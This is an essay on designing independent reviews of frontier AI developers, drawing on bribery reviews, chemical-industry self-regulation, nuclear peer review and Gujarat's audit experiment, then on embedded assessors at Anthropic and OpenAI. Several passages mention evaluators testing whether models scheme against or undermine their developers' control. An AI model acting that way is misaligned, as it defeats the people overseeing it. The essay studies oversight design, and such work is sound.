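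A reviewer who wants a high compliance rate can get one by asking for less. A precise recommendation may lead to more recorded failures and still be more useful, because everyone can see when it is refused. In 2009 the women's rights committee told Denmark to tackle unequal pay with job evaluations that take account of gender. Denmark declined on the ground that discrimination was "a minor problem", which gave Danish campaigners a stated reason they could challenge.

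The data cannot show whether governments listen more to experts or to one another. Haglund and colleagues do not compare compliance rates across the three bodies, and their coding relies largely on governments' self-reports. They also had no compliance data for about a third of the recommendations they identified.

### The bribery reviews

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery probably runs the toughest reviews by governments. It brings together officials from more than forty countries that have promised to prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials. For each review, two member countries supply the lead examiners, who visit the country under review, question prosecutors, judges, companies and journalists, and draft a report that the whole group debates. The country under review can argue over the text but cannot block it. The OECD publishes the report, and about two years later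 the country has to account for what it has done.

The reviews also come in phases. In the first, examiners checked only whether each country had passed an adequate law, and in the second, whether the law worked in practice. Later phases have focused on prosecutions and on whatever the country had left undone at the previous review. Examiners bring the previous recommendations with them, which makes it awkward for a country to repeat an excuse.

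In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by its largest defence company, BAE Systems, citing national security. The working group sent examiners back for an extra review. In its 2008 report, it harshly criticised Britain's outdated law and warned that foreign partners might start to treat British companies with more suspicion. Parliament passed a strict new Bribery Act in 2010. British reformers had wanted such a law for years, so the working group deserves only part of the credit.

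These officials have a motive that diplomats at the Universal Periodic Review mostly lack. If a country stops its companies from paying bribes, they may lose contracts to companies from a country that doesn't, so the stricter country gains when reviewers catch the other one. Similarly, a careful AI developer may lose business to a less careful rival, so it gains when reviewers catch that rival.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure reaches companies. Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam, using a technique that hides any single firm's answer about bribes. After the third phase of reviews began, bribery fell among firms from member countries compared with firms from elsewhere. But the firms had more to fear than a critical report, because American prosecutors were imposing huge fines for foreign bribery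 in the same years, including on European companies. Many member countries had still never punished anyone for it.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to do without either officials or outside experts. Its reputation had been declining before the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and continued to decline afterwards. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

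*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members signed up to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed its own progress and the chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it.

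The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. It relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of meetings a year at which the leading firms could identify the laggards and pressure them.

To test whether the chemical industry's self-regulation worked without sanctions, King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and industry.

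Members, which tended to be the dirtier firms to begin with, cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster while members kept roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have spurred non-members instead of members, by drawing campaigners' attention to the firms that had not joined.

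The study's main comparison controlled for recorded differences such as size, visibility and starting emissions, but not for unrecorded ones, so a selection effect might explain the gap between members and non-members. A second analysis therefore compared each firm with its own record, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed their progress.

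Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticise the data. King and Lenox had to estimate plant sizes in earlier years partly from annual changes in output, which plants reported carelessly. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed the selection problem with *instrumental variables*, factors that push a plant into the programme without otherwise affecting its pollution. They used the rule that companies join as a whole. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more inclined to join. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, the effect should appear at plants like that one. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors, including whether the company had belonged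 to the trade association before the programme existed.

In the raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year during the 1990s among Responsible Care participants and by 2.6 percent among other plants. That advantage disappeared after the correction. In an early version of the analysis, membership made no difference or raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. In the final version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised total toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of progress.

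If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, this method would wrongly attribute the increase in Louisiana's pollution to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked their predictors for consistency with one another, which helps but cannot rule out this error. Still, two studies with different methods found no benefit on average.

Membership could plausibly make a company less careful. King and Lenox call the programme a potential "smoke screen". A company that has signed the codes looks like every other signatory, and after an accident it can point to its membership as proof that it took care. With less outside pressure, it can relax. An AI developer could use a seat on an industry safety body in the same way.

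### What outside certification added

According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the association added a voluntary peer review in 1996, which covered companies' management systems but not their emission levels. In 2005, the association made certification by independent auditors compulsory. The auditors visited headquarters and plants, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007. Certificates lasted three years.

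Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in emissions at member plants after certification began with the change at non-member plants over the same years. A recession or new federal rule that affected both groups equally would therefore not alter the result. They also used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join.

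Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either. Neither result proves that the effect was zero, but both are disappointing given how many audits the industry paid for.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a company with modest goals could pass. The programme also had less to add by then, because government rules covered 75 percent of its original activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

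The auditors under the AI developers' Joint Commitment will likewise assess "controls". Even an independent auditor could certify that a developer has an excellent procedure for testing models without checking whether the latest model passed. To prevent this, the reviewers' instructions have to name the results they must check.

### Accountants and nuclear operators

Rivals have reviewed each other more seriously in accounting. From the late 1970s, American accounting firms examined one another's quality control every three years and issued public opinions that were clean, modified or adverse. Critics called the system mutual back-scratching. Deloitte, for example, gave its rival Arthur Andersen a clean report within weeks of the bankruptcy of Enron, the energy company whose false accounts Andersen had approved. In 2002 Congress replaced the system with a board that inspects audit firms and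 can punish them.

The old reviews gave clients some useful information. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after clean reports and lost clients after critical ones. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no such reaction to the new board's inspection reports. The board's inspectors are more independent, but they publish less of what a client would want to know. Their reports list faults in particular audits without giving an overall verdict, and by law their criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

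This evidence bears directly on how informative the reviews were, but only indirectly on how firms behaved. Clients choose auditors for many reasons, including how agreeable they are, and the new inspections may have improved audits just because firms feared the penalties. The peer reviews were also least informative about the largest firms, where most was at stake, because those firms reviewed one another and did not receive adverse reports. Peer review in frontier AI could have the same problem, since the field has only a few large firms.

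The usual example of successful peer review is the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every two years or so, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work, and then grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn each other's grades at an annual meeting. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits these reviews with a large improvement in safety.

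Several conditions helped INPO's reviewers. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that there were few operators, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

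In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the owner acted on peer reviewers' criticism only after the regulator had shut the reactors. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

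Nobody can say exactly how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. The regulator was tightening its own rules in the same years. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, when nearly every firm in an industry joins a scheme at the same time, there are no firms left to compare them with. An AI body that signed up every large developer in its first month would also leave no comparison group, making its effect hard to measure.

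### The proposed industry body for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan with those of his rivals. Industry would fund his body under federal oversight, and its pre-release reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become compulsory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power to block models from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

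OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relaying a report by The Information, writes that the White House had by then drafted an order for a joint public and private body, but that the plan had stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

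The three companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Li adds that it would spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That could be its most useful job, because a common definition of a "major release" would have prevented several recent disputes over wording. The founders have not decided whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does.

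The comparison with FINRA is generous to the AI body. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal regulator supervises FINRA. Nobody has specified what powers the AI body would have. Without any, it would be more like Responsible Care in 1989, which the leading companies in a frightened industry also founded on their own.

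The plan has two advantages over Responsible Care. It calls for outsiders to test actual models, whereas the chemical codes began with companies assessing their own management practices. The founders have also considered independent people for its senior posts. Li names Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though the organisers had not approached everyone on their list.

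Membership is a bigger worry. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the founders will write standards their smaller competitors cannot meet. A rival could reasonably suspect this whenever a test suits the three companies that designed it.

### What rivals would learn from each other

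Elon Musk has called for something closer to true peer review, in which the big American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" would test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a mild form of review by rivals in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results, including unflattering ones. A rival's engineers are good at this because they know where their own models go wrong. But anyone with an account could have run many of those tests, and neither company examined the other's records or asked whether the other had kept its promises.

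To catch a skipped test, a reviewer needs access to the company's internal records. The logs would show what an unreleased model can do and when the company expects to launch it, and the security records would show where a thief could get in. This information would be very valuable to a competitor, so a company reviewed by a rival would either hide the useful documents or refuse the reviewer.

Rivals may judge each other too harshly or too leniently. A reviewer could exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch, but with three founders taking turns, leniency looks more likely over time. If Google is hard on OpenAI in the spring, OpenAI can retaliate in the autumn, so both have a reason to overlook a few missing logs. Allied states go easy on each other in the Universal Periodic Review, even though those reviews come only every five years.

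### The competition-law problem

Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict what they offer customers. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of their paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

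A review scheme may not need an exemption that broad. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Checking whether a company ran a test it publicly promised to run is very different from agreeing with it on a launch date. Antitrust problems would arise if reviewers from rival firms saw prices or release plans, or if the members agreed to punish one of their own. King and Lenox cite competition law as one reason the chemical association had so little power over its members.

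The penalties that might make an industry body effective, such as a joint refusal to deal with an offender, are the ones most likely to expose its members to legal action. The body could lower that risk by having independent staff handle the confidential material and make the findings. It could also ask the Justice Department, before it starts, whether the government would challenge its rules.

### A mixed panel

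No single kind of reviewer has the necessary knowledge and freedom, so it makes sense to combine them and give each a different job. A panel for one developer might have five members:

- two independent specialists in the dangers concerned, such as biological weapons and computer security
- one tester from a government AI institute
- one engineer who used to work for a frontier developer and has no remaining stake in one
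- a chair who has run inspections in another industry, such as nuclear power or aviation

The developer could object to a panel member with a conflict of interest, but it could not pick the panel. As in the bribery reviews, it could dispute the report but not block it.

Current employees of rival companies would not attend the review, but they could help write the questions in advance because they know how a company might make a weak test look strong. After the reviews, the chief executives could meet once a year to discuss the panel's findings on all their companies, with trade secrets removed and a competition lawyer present. This arrangement combines the ILO's order of events with INPO's use of embarrassment.

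Finding reviewers would be hard but feasible. Reviewing eighteen reports a year from nine developers would require filling ninety reviewer seats. At two weeks of work per seat, that is 180 weeks a year, or about four people working full time. Suitable former engineers would be the hardest to find, because many people who have left frontier developers still own shares in them or now work for a competitor.

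A mixed panel can also deadlock, as the ILO's larger committee did in 2012. A simple majority should therefore be enough to adopt a finding, and members who disagree should be free to publish their reasons. Better membership would not give the panel more power, however. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a model's flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The missing tools she lists include a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check and a duty to fix what the testers find. A voluntary panel could provide a way to report failed checks from its first day, but it would depend on the developer's promise to fix the flaws and would have to check that promise too.

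## Giving reviewers access and keeping them independent

Well-qualified reviewers can still produce a worthless report if the company under review picks them, pays them, decides what they see or edits what they write. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer pick and pay their own reviewers.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Normally, the factory picks the auditor and pays the fee.

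Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the scheme was largely corrupt despite safeguards that were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping measurements. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29 percent of audits had falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

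The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new terms:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat one in five of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
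4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under these terms, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, a drop from 29 percent to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

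Pollution also fell at the plants with the new terms, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. But the audits went to a regulator that could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, and that kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Those plants had more to fear from an accurate audit than an AI developer may have from an accurate review. The regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors. The study is therefore good evidence that better terms make auditors more truthful, but it cannot show that truthful audits would have reduced pollution if nobody had been able to punish the plants.

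The study also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each change depends on the others. For example, if the plant still picked the auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks. The researchers also raised the money for the common pool themselves, so a permanent pool would need another source of funding. AI developers could each pay a share into a fund that somebody else spends, but no current arrangement works that way.

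### Seven terms to settle

A reviewer of an AI developer should settle seven points in writing before starting work. The table lists the main danger of letting the company decide each one.

| Term | What the company could do if it decides |
|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | Choose a lenient one |
| Who pays | Reward leniency with another contract |
| What the reviewer can see | Show only the tests that went well |
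| Whom the reviewer can interview | Keep away the staff who objected |
| Who can cut text | Remove the evidence for an awkward finding |
| Who can delay publication | Release the model before the criticism appears |
| Who can end the contract | Dismiss a reviewer who is about to find something |

The most ambitious current arrangements use *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having such a team and called on other developers to do the same. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. The terms the companies then agreed to differ considerably from each other and from the promises.

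### Selection and pay

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports experts' concern about what this means for the reviewers' independence. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research lab Transluce, says that OpenAI must also approve each person the lab sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks, but a company could also use them to turn away a harsh critic. A company that rejects someone should have to give its reasons in writing, and the reviewer should be free to publish them.

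Money seems to be less of a problem so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

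OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside testers and never makes payment depend on the results. That rules out directly paying for favorable results. But testers who hope for another contract, or unpaid testers who hope for another invitation, still have a reason to please the company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. After Gyges wrote, METR published its first embedded assessment, which was somewhat critical of Anthropic, so the ties evidently did not stop METR from criticizing the company. They might matter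 more when a finding could prevent Anthropic from launching a product.

A conflict of interest can also arise without a fee or friendship. One of OpenAI's four assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but Goodfire should not count as an independent reviewer in the same way as the other three.

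### What reviewers can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, points out that a model could do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, which can't be examined by testing the model alone. Apollo says tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, because it arose much earlier in development.

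Reviewers who check whether developers keep their promises have another reason to want access. If a developer promised to run a test at the start of training or to guard its model weights, reviewers can't tell from the finished model whether the developer kept that promise.

METR tried a broader approach early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR published the results that May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had cut no other information important to its conclusions. Asking four rivals for the same access in the same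 month also makes it harder for one company to call the request unreasonable when the other three have granted it.

METR gained more access to Anthropic that summer. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's team employee-like access. Anthropic supplies the six-member team with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

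METR's access revealed that Anthropic was less confident in private than in public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but nobody could have learned from the public report how uncertain Anthropic was.

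OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with four assessors, each of which works on a defined task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- **METR** is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring.
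- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It can use a handful of models and read selected records.
- **Goodfire** is to analyse the inner workings of models during training.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes them because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more.

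One of Transluce's terms would be worth copying in every review. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Under this term, a company can still withhold a test log, but readers will know that the reviewer asked for it.

### Whom reviewers can talk to

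Reviewers need to talk to employees because a log can show that a test took place without showing that the team ran it in a hurry on an old version of the model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must also bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An unapproved engineer who believes that colleagues skipped a safety test therefore cannot discuss it with Apollo privately. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but assessors would need to know whom to ask for, so this does not help an employee who has something to report.

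Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. A better rule would let the reviewer choose whom to interview, speak to them without company lawyers or managers present, and publish any claim that a document or a second witness supports.

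### Who controls the text

The companies have given up a good deal of control over publication in the past year. In November 2025, extracts from OpenAI's contracts showed that outside testers needed written approval before publishing their work. Anthropic had a similar power over METR under older terms that still applied to a review published in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto still makes every published review harder to trust, because readers see only those the company allowed.

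Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. In the end, Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded METR team but kept the right to require narrow redactions.

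The first big report under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that evidence had been cut and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

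The public is better off than it would be with Anthropic's account alone, but readers cannot check METR's reasoning on the central points, so they have to trust METR instead of the company. The subject also made disclosure unusually difficult. A person with experience of the labs told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what the labs consider crucial intellectual property, and rivals would be especially interested in how Anthropic speeds up its research. A review of whether the company ran a promised test on the promised date should need far less redaction.

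OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds a serious problem in one. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about cuts or access there. This is better than appealing to the manager who requested the cut, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under review. An outside referee, acceptable to both sides and bound to secrecy, could read the disputed passages and decide which would help a competitor or an attacker.

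Delays in publishing findings need a separate rule. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for its assessors that include time to fix a problem before the findings appear. This is sensible for a security hole that thieves could use, but it makes no sense for a skipped test, which the company can no longer run before the release. A delay without a fixed limit could also make a finding useless. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro after three months, so a review held back for that long would have appeared when the model was already out of date.

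### Who can end the contract

The embedded teams are there because the companies invited them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Under the Joint Commitment, a company could dismiss its auditor but would have to replace it with another external auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI's agreements are also short. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the next assessment. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants under the new terms could not dismiss their auditor to get a better report. A developer could give its reviewer nearly the same protection by appointing it for a fixed, non-renewable term of two or three years. If the developer ended the appointment early, it would have to publish its reasons, and the reviewer could publish whatever it had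 found so far.

The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Early models and selected results, with deeper access where necessary | Written approval before publication |
| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction |
| METR inside Anthropic, from August 2026 | Employee-like by October, with interviews and internal data | Redaction, no veto |
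| Apollo inside OpenAI, four months | Selected models and records, approved employees | Redaction, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Redaction, and nothing on internal-only models |

Both companies link these arrangements to the auditors they promised the White House they would hire by the end of December. Each signer of the Joint Commitment picks its own auditor, so the other four could each appoint one on worse terms than any of these and still say they had complied.

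### Following the framework and being safe

A reviewer can ask whether the company followed its safety framework or whether the model is safe, and the answers may differ. A company might skip a required test on a harmless model, or follow every step of a weak framework and still release a dangerous one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who asked only whether the models were dangerous would have been reassured and would have missed a possible failure to recognise that a commitment applied.

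In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of its models automating research was very low. In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR found the miscounted answer by reviewing documents, without working in Anthropic's office, so reviewers with limited access can still catch some errors in a self-report.

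Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent outsider regularly assess whether a developer is following its own framework. They expect such reviews to increase compliance and to give staff, investors and the public more reason to believe the company. They also list drawbacks, including security risks, expense and damage to the company's reputation, and think that practices from other industries could reduce them. They offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for practical choices such as who conducts the review, what information they use and how much they publish, so a company that would refuse a comprehensive review could start with a minimal one.

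Checking whether a company kept its promise also takes different skills from judging whether its model is safe. A compliance reviewer compares the text of the promise with dated records that show which version of the model the company tested, when, who signed the result and whether the required response followed. An experienced auditor could do much of this with some technical help. Judging safety requires specialists, who may disagree even when they have seen everything.

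A report should therefore give separate verdicts on compliance and safety. The reviewer should first say whether the company kept each promise, broke it, or wrote it too vaguely to tell. The safety verdict should come afterwards, so that a company cannot excuse a missed test by pointing out that the model turned out to be harmless. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators included checking that companies keep their commitments. OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on how its models behave and how well it tests and monitors them. They may well improve safety, but nobody's main task is to check each promise in OpenAI's safety framework.

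### Secrets, security and the shortage of reviewers

Developers worry that reviewers will carry secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. An observer might be acceptable while a reviewer reads source code, but should leave before an interview begins, since few engineers will criticise their employer in front of a colleague taking notes.

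Anthropic gives a good answer to the objection about secrecy. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators who can publish reasoned conclusions. By this argument, the case for giving reviewers access is stronger when a company has more to keep secret.

A reviewer who holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Companies can avoid much of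 this danger by keeping the material on their own premises and equipment, as OpenAI is doing with Transluce. Thieves can then steal less from the reviewer, but the reviewer depends on the company to keep the records intact.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to solve. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks of work (2.5 people × 11 weeks), mostly on a single question. The five-member panel described earlier would have only ten person-weeks for each review. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Reviewers without the right expertise could learn very little even with months of access.

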